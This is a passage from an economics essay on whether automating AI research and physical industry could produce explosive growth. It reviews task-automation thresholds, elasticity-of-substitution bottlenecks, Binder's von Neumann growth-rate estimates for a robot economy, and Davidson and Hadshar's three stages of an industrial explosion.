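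AI could also learn more from each real experiment. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best ones and analysing their results. Learning twice as much from each experiment has the same effect as doubling the number of laboratories. Nobody knows how much more AI could learn this way. Scientists probably waste many experiments today, but if thinking and experiments were strict complements, speeding up research a thousandfold without running more experiments would require learning a thousand times as much from each one.

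Running more experiments in parallel helps where they don't depend on one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a more pessimistic model, based on a suggestion by Trammell, in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. Extra researchers take on the work that can be done in parallel, and after that they can do little but wait. In this model, a ten-millionfold rise in research effort raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% to about 20% a year, which is still a thirteenfold speed-up. But the model leaves out diminishing returns as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that, once these are included, the case for a century of technological progress in a decade is less clear.

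The remaining reply is that AI could automate the laboratory, at first by directing human technicians and later by controlling robots. A robot that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a technician on a 40-hour week, and it would not need to learn manual skills from videos. It can also look after many more cells than a technician can, although it can't make them divide faster.

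The number of laboratories could grow considerably before physical output did. Research uses about 3% of the economy's output, and a third of that, about 1% of output, pays for things other than labour. Expanding these physical inputs tenfold would therefore use about 10% of output. With unlimited thinking and σ = 0.5, research effort would then be 33 times today's. At β = 3.1, physical productivity would double in about seven years, but the next doubling would take about 60 years. A hundredfold expansion would use all of today's output, so laboratories could grow that much only if the economy produced equipment much faster than it does now.

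## How much automation outside AI research would be enough?

Laboratories, chip factories and power stations must be paid for out of the economy's output. If AI raises output even slightly, there is more to spend on equipment and on computers to run AI, which raises output again. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with the feedback inside AI research. They calculate what share of tasks AI would have to take over, and in which sectors, before growth becomes explosive. The share is low, mainly because their baseline model assumes an elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour of σ = 1.

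### Four loops

Everything in the model runs through AI labour, the amount of work that AI systems can do. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each chip and the efficiency of the software. An increase in AI labour leads to a further increase in four ways:

- In software research, AI finds better algorithms, so the same chips do more work.
- In hardware research, AI designs better chips.
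- In general research, AI improves technology in the rest of the economy. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips.
- In production, AI does some of the work of making goods and services, which also raises output and pays for more chips.

Growth explodes if a 1% increase in AI labour comes back through these loops as an increase of more than 1%. With Davidson and colleagues' estimates, that happens when

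software share + 5 × hardware share + 0.53 × general research share + output share > 1

Each share is the fraction of a sector's tasks that AI has taken over from people.

The coefficients depend on β, the exponent for diminishing returns to research, and on labour's share of income. When σ = 1, a 1% increase in AI labour raises a sector's research effort by f%, where f is the sector's automation share. In the long run, 1% more research effort improves a technology by 1/β percent. Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for chips therefore gives a coefficient of 5, and the coefficient of 1 for software corresponds to a β of 1.

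For general research, a β of 3.1 gives a coefficient of only 0.32, but investment magnifies the effect because higher output leads to more capital, which raises output again. If capital earns 40% of income, the total effect is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or 1/0.6, times the initial one, which raises the coefficient to 0.32/0.6, or 0.53. In production, multiplying labour's 60% share of income by the same 1/0.6 gives a coefficient of 1.

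If AI takes over 13% of the tasks in every sector, the left-hand side is 0.13 × 7.53, or 0.98, just below the boundary of 1, so the threshold is slightly above 13%. Fully automating software research alone gives exactly 1. Automating hardware research alone is enough once AI does more than 20% of it. If AI takes over equal shares of software and hardware research and nothing else, the threshold is 17%.

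Growth would speed up before the economy reached the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate of output.

In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, which makes the left-hand side of the condition 1.33, and a singularity follows within six years. The condition does not determine the speed of the explosion, which could take many decades if the value were only just above 1. The explosion is fast in the simulation because AI is already improving fast. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computation needed to train a model of given performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Together, these trends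 increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year.

### How much of the growth reaches goods?

In this model, a singularity can begin with very little growth in the output of goods. By the same reasoning as before, 1% more AI labour eventually raises output by a percentage equal to the output share plus 0.53 times the general research share. The table shows what this implies for a millionfold increase in AI labour. Its figures are upper limits because technology and capital take time to catch up.

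| Tasks that AI has taken over | Left-hand side of the condition | Output after a millionfold rise in AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 13% in every sector | 0.98 | 16 times |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | no change |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.00 | no change |
| 17% of software and hardware research | 1.02 | no change |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 2.9 times |

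When AI works only on software and chips, it has no effect on other goods, because nobody uses it to make them. Even in the six-year case, a millionfold increase in AI labour raises output less than threefold. A tenfold increase in output would require AI labour to grow about ten-trillion-fold.

Most of the growth in goods therefore comes just before the blow-up date, where the model is least believable. Ord's argument that every round of improvement takes some minimum time applies especially here. A new chip can't help design the next one until it is made and installed, and the loop through investment also has to wait for construction.

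The model also does not distinguish between cognitive and physical tasks. The 5% of production that AI takes over could consist entirely of office work, with every builder and miner still doing the same job by hand. A singularity would still occur, because at σ = 1 a fixed amount of physical work can support unlimited output. The low threshold is therefore not evidence that physical bottlenecks are weak, because setting σ = 1 already assumes they are.

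### Why chips count for so much

Hardware research has the largest coefficient because chips have responded strongly to research in the past. At β = 0.2, doubling research effort on chips eventually makes them 32 times as good. Doubling research effort on software makes it twice as efficient, and doubling it in the rest of the economy raises productivity there by about 25%. Better chips also make AI workers more productive at every task.

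This coefficient matters more than any other for the 13% threshold. If β for chips were 0.4 in future, hardware would count 2.5 times and the threshold would rise to 20% of tasks in every sector. If β were 1, the threshold would be 28%. Chip research could well become harder, since engineers have already made transistors extremely small. It also needs factories and test equipment, which the condition treats as easy to replace with more thinking.

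The software coefficient determines whether fully automating software research is enough on its own. Published central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, according to a comparison by Tadepalli. With either figure, the threshold for all sectors stays between 12% and 14%. But these estimates describe periods when people did almost all the research. In a 2026 research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two researchers call the effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in their models of this feedback. The two, who wrote the underlying paper with seven other economists, describe its calibration as "very loose".

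A fixed factor such as land makes little difference. If land earns 10% of income and capital earns 30% instead of 40%, the coefficients for general research and production fall to 0.46 and 0.86, and the threshold for all sectors rises only from 13.3% to 13.7%. Full automation of production would no longer reach the threshold by itself, but even slight automation of chip research would make up the difference. The result again depends on σ = 1. Land slows the loops in this calculation but does not cap output.

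### A race between automation and bottlenecks

If tasks are complements, the same amount of automation has a much smaller effect. At σ = 0.5, if AI can do 5% of production tasks, it raises effective labour by at most 11%, however much AI labour there is. If it can do 13% of tasks, the limit is 32%. The feedback loops therefore weaken as AI labour becomes abundant.

More automation can offset this. To see how much is needed, let M be AI labour, L human labour and f the automation share. When people do only the tasks that AI cannot do, the sector's effective labour is

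[f^(1/σ) · M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The loops keep their strength as long as the AI term does not shrink relative to the human term. The ratio of the two terms is

(f/(1−f))^(1/σ) · (M/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

As M/L grows, the second factor falls, so f/(1−f) must rise fast enough to compensate. Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth to survive bottlenecks is therefore that the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks shrinks at least (1−σ) times as fast as the ratio of AI to human labour grows. The loops must also be strong enough to begin with.

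At σ = 0.5, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks has to halve each time AI labour quadruples relative to human labour. Suppose AI does 20% of tasks at the start, so there are four unautomated tasks for every automated one. After a fourfold increase in AI labour, the ratio must fall to two to one, so AI must do 33% of tasks. After a sixteenfold increase, AI must do 50%. The table continues the calculation and adds other values of σ.

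| Growth in AI labour relative to human labour | Share needed at σ = 0.3 | Share needed at σ = 0.5 | Share needed at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 100 times | 86% | 71% | 44% |
| 10,000 times | 99.4% | 96% | 71% |
| 1 million times | 99.97% | 99.6% | 89% |

At σ = 1, automating 20% of tasks would remain enough as AI labour grew. If tasks are complements (σ < 1), the share that must be automated keeps rising, so the pace of automation matters more than its level at any one time. If AI labour grew tenfold a year, as effective computing power has recently, then at σ = 0.5 AI would have to go from automating 20% of tasks to 96% in four years.

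Past automation was much slower than that. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks in US private business fell by about 2.2% a year between 2000 and 2023. At σ = 0.5, that pace can keep up with growth of only 4.4% a year in the ratio of machine to human labour.

If AI can never do some of the tasks, those tasks eventually limit effective labour. At σ = 0.5, if people must always do 10% of the tasks, effective labour can't exceed 100 times what people could supply without machines. If they must do 1%, the limit is 10,000 times. At σ = 0.3, the limits are about 27 and 720 times. There would be no singularity in any of these cases, but output could still grow enormously before the limit took hold. If AI took over every cognitive task and no physical ones, and there were equal numbers of each, the limit at σ = 0.5 would be the fourfold gain from Korinek and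 Suh's formula.

An explosion is possible even if the share of tasks done by humans never reaches zero, provided that it keeps shrinking fast enough. We therefore need to know whether automating the last few per cent of tasks will take years or generations.

### Would machines take over every bottleneck?

There is an economic reason to expect automation to continue until no bottleneck is left. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computation can replace a person at any kind of work, and that the economy's computing resources grow without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand with the economy or become infinitely valuable, and supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which doesn't have to do either for output to grow forever. His possible examples of bottleneck work include producing food, shelter and energy and maintaining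 infrastructure, which are largely physical.

Restrepo defines a bottleneck more broadly than usual. At σ = 1, output can grow without limit while physical work stays fixed, but he still counts physical work as a bottleneck because its value also rises without limit.

Suppose only people do some bottleneck task while computers do more and more of everything else. The value of the human task keeps rising, but the cost of doing it with computers is finite, so automating it eventually becomes worthwhile. Computers therefore end up doing all bottleneck work, and output then grows at the same rate as computing resources. If computers also do scientific research, that growth rate is multiplied by 1 + 1/β. With the economy-wide β of 3.1, output would grow by about 13% a year if computing resources grew by 10% a year.

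Restrepo's model has no singularity because he takes the growth rate of computing resources as given. If the economy instead paid for computers out of its output, as in Davidson and colleagues' model, full automation of production and general research would put the left-hand side of their condition at 1.53 or more, and growth would explode.

The argument about incentives is sound, but it relies on automation having a finite cost, which is much easier to accept for bookkeeping than for plumbing. For physical work, Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines they need, and he treats computing resources as a bundle of computation and energy, so the supply of machines never limits output. He notes that total computing capacity might rise from about 10^21 operations a second today to 10^54 in the long run, but more computation does not imply more excavators. If robots are the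 scarce resource, a more faithful reading of his result is that output grows as fast as the economy can build robots.

He also distinguishes two kinds of delay that could each hold up physical work. Sometimes nobody yet knows how to automate a task, and wages for people who can do it may stay high until a breakthrough makes them drop. In other cases the method exists, but computing power is too scarce to be worth using on it, so automation spreads gradually from the least demanding tasks to the most. Superintelligence could remove the first delay quickly, but for jobs that need a robot body, the second would last until there were enough robots.

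### A simulation with bottlenecks built in

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats tasks as complements from the start. Investment in chips and research increases effective computing power, which allows AI to do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 0.61, and expanding the stock of machines or computers very quickly incurs high adjustment costs.

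In simulations from Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), annual growth can exceed 20% when AI is able to do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires about 50% to 70%. They also simulated an economy in which AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation and became explosive around full automation.

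Growth can be this fast while people still do most of the work because partial automation can bring a large one-off gain. With σ = 0.61 and 30% of tasks automated, unlimited AI labour can raise effective labour about 2.5-fold if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Spread over five years, that is growth of 20% a year, but growth would fade if automation stopped at 30%. At 40% automation, the limit is 3.7-fold if workers can move and 2.2-fold if they can't, which helps to explain why growth is slower in the version with obstacles.

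Potlogea and Ho do not believe GATE's default forecast that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. The model calculates the investment that a far-sighted planner would choose, which for 2025 was $25 trillion, roughly half of what all the world's workers earn. Potlogea and Ho are not sure why actual investment is so much lower. Regulation and uncertainty may be partly responsible, but investors may also know of obstacles that the model omits.

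For physical output, the most serious of these omissions is robotics. GATE has a single list of tasks that differ in how much computation they need, so in the model bricklaying can be automated once there is enough computing power. The results show that complementarity alone does not rule out very fast growth while automation is spreading, but they are little evidence of whether automation could spread to manual work at that pace. GATE may underestimate growth in other ways. It leaves out all technological progress outside AI, including the second channel, in which AI invents better physical technology, and it does not allow a software-driven intelligence explosion.

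### Is AI research winning its own race?

Researchers have made some measurements of whether automation outpaces bottlenecks in AI research itself. Tadepalli's model holds computing hardware and the number of human researchers fixed. AI can then improve in what he calls capability, the share of research tasks it can do, or efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing on tasks it already performs. An explosion requires enough of both, and neither can replace the other.

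The capability requirement is a version of the race condition, with the same factor of 1 − σ. Nobody has a full list of research tasks to check it against, so Tadepalli starts from the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR found that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do.

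He attributes 46% of this progress to software and the rest to growing hardware. On that split, software progress alone shrinks the human share of AI research by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Efficiency gains increase the AI labour that the same hardware provides about 2.5-fold a year. At his σ of 0.61, the human share would have to shrink by a factor of only 1.4 a year to keep up with that increase, so automation is much faster than it needs to be.

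Efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limit, and it is the tighter constraint in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the process. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of the simulations, the capability condition in 85%, and both in only 49%. The estimates leave out the computing power needed for experiments, and they rest on the assumption that the pattern in METR's 96 test tasks also holds for much longer research tasks.

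A review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), likewise concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. It finds that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

This is good evidence that bottlenecks in software can be removed quickly. We can't extend the trend to physical work, where a task's length is not the only thing that makes it hard for machines. A mechanic can change a wheel in a few minutes, but an AI that can complete a week of programming can't do it without a body. There is no comparable data series on how fast the human share of manual tasks is falling.

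Tadepalli's efficiency requirement also applies to robots. If AI learns to do more research tasks while its computing power and efficiency stay the same, it only spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. The total work done can never exceed what people and AI could supply together. Similarly, automating every task in Korinek and Suh's example only doubled output because the stock of machines was fixed. For physical output to explode, robots would have to become much more numerous or much faster, and also do more kinds of work.

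## How fast could machines build more machines?

An intelligence explosion might produce designs for excellent robots, but people or machines would still have to build them in large numbers. Robots could do this by running the factories that make robots, along with the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply those factories. The economy would then produce its own physical inputs, and the limit they place on output would rise as fast as machines could build more machines.

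### Growth without new ideas

Adding machines can't drive growth for long while people still do part of the work. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1 and capital earns 40% of income, doubling the number of machines with the same workers raises output by a factor of only 2^0.4, or about 1.3. But twice as many machines wear out each year, so eventually all investment goes into replacing them, and further growth requires more people or better ideas. If machines can do all the work, however, doubling them doubles every input, and output doubles too.

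Suppose that a unit of capital makes q units of new capital a year, after the cost of materials, and that a fraction δ of all capital wears out. If the economy reinvests everything, its capital K follows

dK/dt = (q − δ) · K

The growth rate is g = q − δ, where q is the amount of new equipment each unit of capital makes per year and δ is the fraction of capital lost to wear each year. The doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g. If a dollar's worth of equipment makes 80 cents' worth of new equipment a year and loses 10 cents to wear, g is 0.7 and the economy doubles about once a year. This rate is high but constant, and it would rise only if the machines also got better.

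Today's economy falls far short of this rate because it can't manufacture workers. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that there is no benefit to building a factory if no one can staff it. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

### The von Neumann growth rate

A real economy has hundreds of industries that supply one another, so its growth rate depends on the whole supply chain. A two-industry example shows how to calculate that rate. Making $1 of machinery a year takes 40 cents of materials and 80 cents' worth of installed machines. Making $1 of materials a year takes 20 cents of other materials and $1 worth of installed machines. To make $100 of machinery a year, this economy needs $50 of materials a year and $130 worth of installed machines. The new machinery equals 77% of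 that stock, so if 10% of the stock wears out each year, it can grow at a rate of 0.67 a year.

This is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which it can expand if it reinvests all its output. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculates it for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and official figures on how much equipment each industry has and how fast the equipment wears out. He assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, except that robots and computers replace all the workers.

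Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, replacing about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, so the body pays for itself in six weeks. Every automated worker, manual or not, also needs computing power. Binder's central estimate is that a $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers, who would together be paid $9 million a year.

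The growth rate also depends on how many hours a week factories run. In the table, a rate of 0.69 means the economy doubles every year.

| Factory hours | Free labour | Central robot and computing costs | Tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

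The central estimate is a growth rate of 0.788 a year, assuming factories run around the clock with normal downtime. At that rate, the economy doubles in about ten and a half months. If costs are ten times higher, doubling takes 18 months. The same method gives comparable results for other rich countries.

Robots and computers have such a small effect because they make up little of a fast-growing economy's output. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot factories account for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction and machinery account for much more, at nearly 20% and 17%, compared with 4.7% and 1.1% today.

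The tenfold case also roughly covers robots that cost $30,000 but do only a tenth as much work as Binder assumes. It may not cover the full uncertainty about computing. Binder takes his central figure for the computing power needed to match a human brain from a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith, which gives a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. If that range extends by the same factor above and below the central figure, the computing could cost a hundred times the central value.

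A larger uncertainty is whether an industry can grow to many times its size without changing its methods. The tables show the average inputs of industries at their present size, and the calculation assumes that doubling the inputs always doubles the output. This is plausible for a second steelworks beside the first, but less certain for a machinery industry that has to grow to 16 times its present share of the economy.

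### Poorer ores and the end of cheap oil

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits first, so extracting each tonne of metal or barrel of oil would take more equipment. Binder measures the effect by raising the capital that mines and wells need and recalculating the central rate of 0.788.

| Industries affected | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
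| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All mining and drilling | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Metals barely slow growth because mining them takes so little of the economy's capital. Copper is one of the harder cases. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock means mining about as much copper as has ever been mined. Typical ore today contains 0.5% copper. By the time the economy has grown tenfold, miners would be working ore with about 0.15%, and each tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining capital. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and the energy needed to extract them jumps by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Before then, manufacturers could switch most electrical uses to aluminium, which is far more abundant and makes thicker but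 lighter cables.

Oil is a more serious constraint. Building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The growth rate would be 0.45 if the economy ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 if it ran on nuclear power. Both figures use projected costs for 2030, and the solar figure is optimistic because four hours of storage can't supply factories that run all night.

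### Building time and consumption

Materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. When the economy doubles every ten months, leaving capital idle for two years is very expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how delays affect growth in an economy with a single industry. If output takes τ years to become working capital, and wear is negligible, the growth rate solves

g = q · e^(−gτ)

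With q = 0.8 and a delay of six months, the growth rate g is 0.59, compared with 0.8 without the delay. If machines became ten times as productive, q would rise to 8, but g would rise only to 2.4, about four times its earlier value. The same delay therefore reduces growth by a larger proportion as technology improves, so very fast growth depends on shortening delays.

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. The average delay between using materials and opening the factory is about half the construction time, because builders use the last materials just before it opens. The central rate falls from 0.79 to 0.59 if the average delay is a month for equipment and six months for buildings, and if mining and energy capital costs are doubled.

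That figure still leaves nothing for people to consume. If they consume half of all output, growth is half as fast. Economists often calculate the best split between consumption and investment from how much people value the future and how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. Binder's illustration of this approach gives a growth rate of 0.32 per year, or a doubling every 2.2 years.

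Electrification would slow growth further. If delays reduced growth by about the same proportion in a fully electric economy, the growth rate would be roughly 0.4 per year with full reinvestment and 0.2 if people consumed half of output. At the lower rate, the economy would double every three and a half years. That is much slower than the central estimate but about seven times as fast as current US growth.

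### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's mix is far from it. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition with 71 industries. It assumes that robots and AI can do all work from the start, living standards never fall, and a planner directs everything else towards growth. In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses energy as the best single measure of the economy's size.

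| Energy output | Factory hours as today | Around the clock | Around the clock, half-year delay, half of output reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years | not given |

With a one-year delay and only 30% of output reinvested, the first doubling takes just under seven years. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials saves a few months at most, because people still use the buildings or, like houses, they are of little use to a factory. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder notes that Epoch AI considers production of 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year plausible by 2030 if demand surges.

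Surprisingly, it matters little how much investors put in at the start. Suppose they send a steady flow of investment I into a fully automated sector that reinvests all its own output. If K* is the capital that this sector needs to match today's economy, it gets there after

t = (1/g) · ln(1 + g · K*/I)

Because I appears only inside the logarithm, a much smaller investment causes only a moderate delay. Binder finds that total output doubles in about five years if investors commit 13% of GDP, and in about twelve if they commit 0.1%.

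These times start on the day machines can do everything, when real investors would not act with a planner's foresight. The planner in GATE, Epoch AI's model, also invests far more than real investors do. Binder's first doubling time is therefore closer to a technical minimum than a forecast, although an economy that had been automating for years would start with a better mix of industries.

### Cheaper machines and older methods

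In his first two parts, Binder keeps the production methods of 2017, which firms chose because labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In a robot economy, labour would be cheap and capital expensive. In the third part, he estimates that known methods better suited to those conditions could raise the von Neumann rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

Firms could do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. They could also build machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, output would grow about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine designed to last that long would make a negligible contribution to total output for almost all of its life.

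Old methods are useful for the same reason. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less capital per tonne of steel. If we assume labour is free, the US economy's von Neumann rate has more than halved since then. Manufacturers progressed mainly by replacing workers with more and better machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output.

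Binder is most confident about the savings from removing offices and other facilities for people, which bring the rate to 0.88 after allowing for construction delays. The rest depends on less certain guesses, such as how cheaply engineers could build a machine that only needs to last a few years.

### Can solar panels multiply fast enough?

A power source can't multiply faster than it produces the energy needed to build another like it. Today's solar panels take about 1.6 years to produce that much energy (their energy payback time), which limits the growth rate of an economy that runs on them to 0.64 a year, however cheap everything else becomes. A reader of the online version of the essay *The Industrial Explosion* raised this objection. Another replied that it applies only to current panels, since some plants, such as duckweed, double within days using sunlight.

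The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* supports the reply with a design for a solar panel that resembles the plastic film farmers spread over their fields. The panel needs to last only a year, so it uses very little material. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Binder estimates that the power supply could double in about 16 days, after accounting for the factories that make the system and the time needed to build them.

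This requires technology that no one has yet used at scale. The panels use perovskites, a newer class of solar material, and the batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Energy is also only one limit on growth. In Binder's tables, making all energy free raises the whole economy's growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5. Machine tools and steel then become the main constraints, and he thinks robots and chips might limit growth even more because their supply chains are long.

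### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect this process to unfold in three stages as technology improves.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them and coordinates the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers taking up manual jobs. They multiply these gains and round the result to a tenfold increase in physical output. A summary in the online version gives the time as "within a few years".

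The tenfold estimate is probably too high. The threefold gain is based on the gap between top firms and the average. According to Binder, a US factory near the top of its industry gets about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one, and only about a third of such differences comes from things AI could supply, such as better management. That suggests a gain of about 17%. Doubling the number of manual workers would also multiply output by only about 1.5 if they had to share the existing machinery. These two changes reduce the total to about 3.5 times.

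The second stage begins when robots can do all physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year with present technology, whereas the last doubling of the world's robots took six years. They reach this figure in two ways:

- US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for each dollar of physical capital. With compounding, capital would double in a little under a year and a half. Running day and night under AI management could shorten this to a year or less.
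- A $100,000 robot that works day and night, and faster than an average worker, would earn its price in about five months. New factories and hurried construction would lengthen this to one or two years, and cheap AI labour would then bring it back to about one.

Davidson and Hadshar give the second estimate less weight because it uses today's wages, which would fall once robots were plentiful, while the time needed to build a robot factory would stay the same. The first estimate uses a method similar to Binder's, and they credit him with suggesting it, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it seems.

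The growth rate would rise as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes n doublings, the number of robots follows the same equation as self-improving AI, with φ = 1/n. Starting from a one-year doubling time, the number of robots would become infinite after 1.4 years if n is 1, 4.3 years if n is 3 and 7.2 years if n is 5. Construction delays would prevent this in reality, as the formula with τ shows. The range for n comes from other industries, where costs fell as production grew. Some of those savings came from research that was happening anyway, so speeding up robot production might not speed up the fall in costs by as much.

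In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build a wide range of products. Small things can take in materials faster relative to their weight, and small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time for robots. This is weak evidence about industry, because flies and rats eat complex molecules that other organisms have already made and only have to produce more of themselves. A robot economy would have to start from ore and make everything from chips to cranes.

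### Why robots would lag behind software

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion because cognitive tasks are easier to automate than physical ones. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does. It also produces documents and code that AI can learn from, whereas data on how people handle objects are expensive to collect.

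They also expect it to run more slowly, partly because the underlying technology improves more slowly. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that robots take one to four years. Robots also take longer to copy. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but building millions of copies of a perfect robot would take years.

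In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill nevertheless argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that factories can build more factories without any new ideas, so diminishing returns to research matter less. The physical loop would still be slower than the software one.

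### Robots in late 2026

All of these rates depend on machines that can do every physical task growth requires, and current robots are far from that. In August 2026, Binder reported that the best systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models could operate robot arms and fly drones. Developers train the low-level control for these tasks on recordings of people operating robots remotely.

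Prices for humanoid robots vary widely because the robots differ so much. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. In the first part of his study, Binder puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because firms make them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. He says current production is near zero compared with the tens of millions of robots that the transition he describes would need within a few years.

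He expects prices to fall to car-industry levels, since humanoid robots and cars use similar parts. There is no reliable record of how quickly robot prices fall. The only estimate Davidson and Hadshar found is from the investment firm ARK Invest, which estimated that costs halve with each doubling of production but did not publish the data. A slow fall in prices would reduce growth less than one might expect, because the rate would still be 0.46 if costs were ten times as high.

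Reliability may matter more than price. A robot that folds laundry in a demonstration might still drop one shirt in twenty. Binder's six-week payback also requires the robot to work nearly every hour of the year. A $30,000 robot that worked ten hours a day at half a person's speed would do about as much as one full-time worker and pay for itself in about seven months. That would still be a good investment, but only if the robot rarely broke things or needed help from a person.

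Binder argues that poor control, not hardware, has held robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. This shows that simple hardware can do skilled work when a capable mind controls it. But people used such machines only where no one could be present, partly because a remote operator costs as much as a worker on site. The examples do not show that a robot hand can work as fast as a human hand on ordinary jobs.

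### Chips and the tasks left to people

Chip-making could slow the process, since every robot needs computing power and an advanced chip factory is among the hardest things to build. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips take up only a small share of the capital in a fast-growing economy, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long delays. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his tables. That is a real possibility, because an average for the electronics industry is a poor guide to how quickly the few firms that make the most advanced chip-making equipment could expand. Robots that could work with older, simpler chips would ease the problem.

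Some physical tasks might also stay with people. Binder calculates that if people have to do one task in twenty, production can still grow 20-fold, because the workers freed from the other tasks can all move to that one. Korinek and Suh's formula gives the same limit when tasks are strict complements (σ = 0), and at σ = 0.5 the limit would be 400-fold.

These limits leave a lot of room for growth, but an economy that doubled every year would reach the first of them in a little over four years. Machines would have to learn the last tasks within that time, or growth would slow sharply. Those tasks are also likely to be the hardest, such as repairing an unfamiliar machine in a cramped space, and an accountant could not learn to do them quickly. Services such as babysitting matter less, because even if people always prefer a human babysitter, which could hold down real GDP, robots could still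 make physical goods such as steel.

### Regulation and demand

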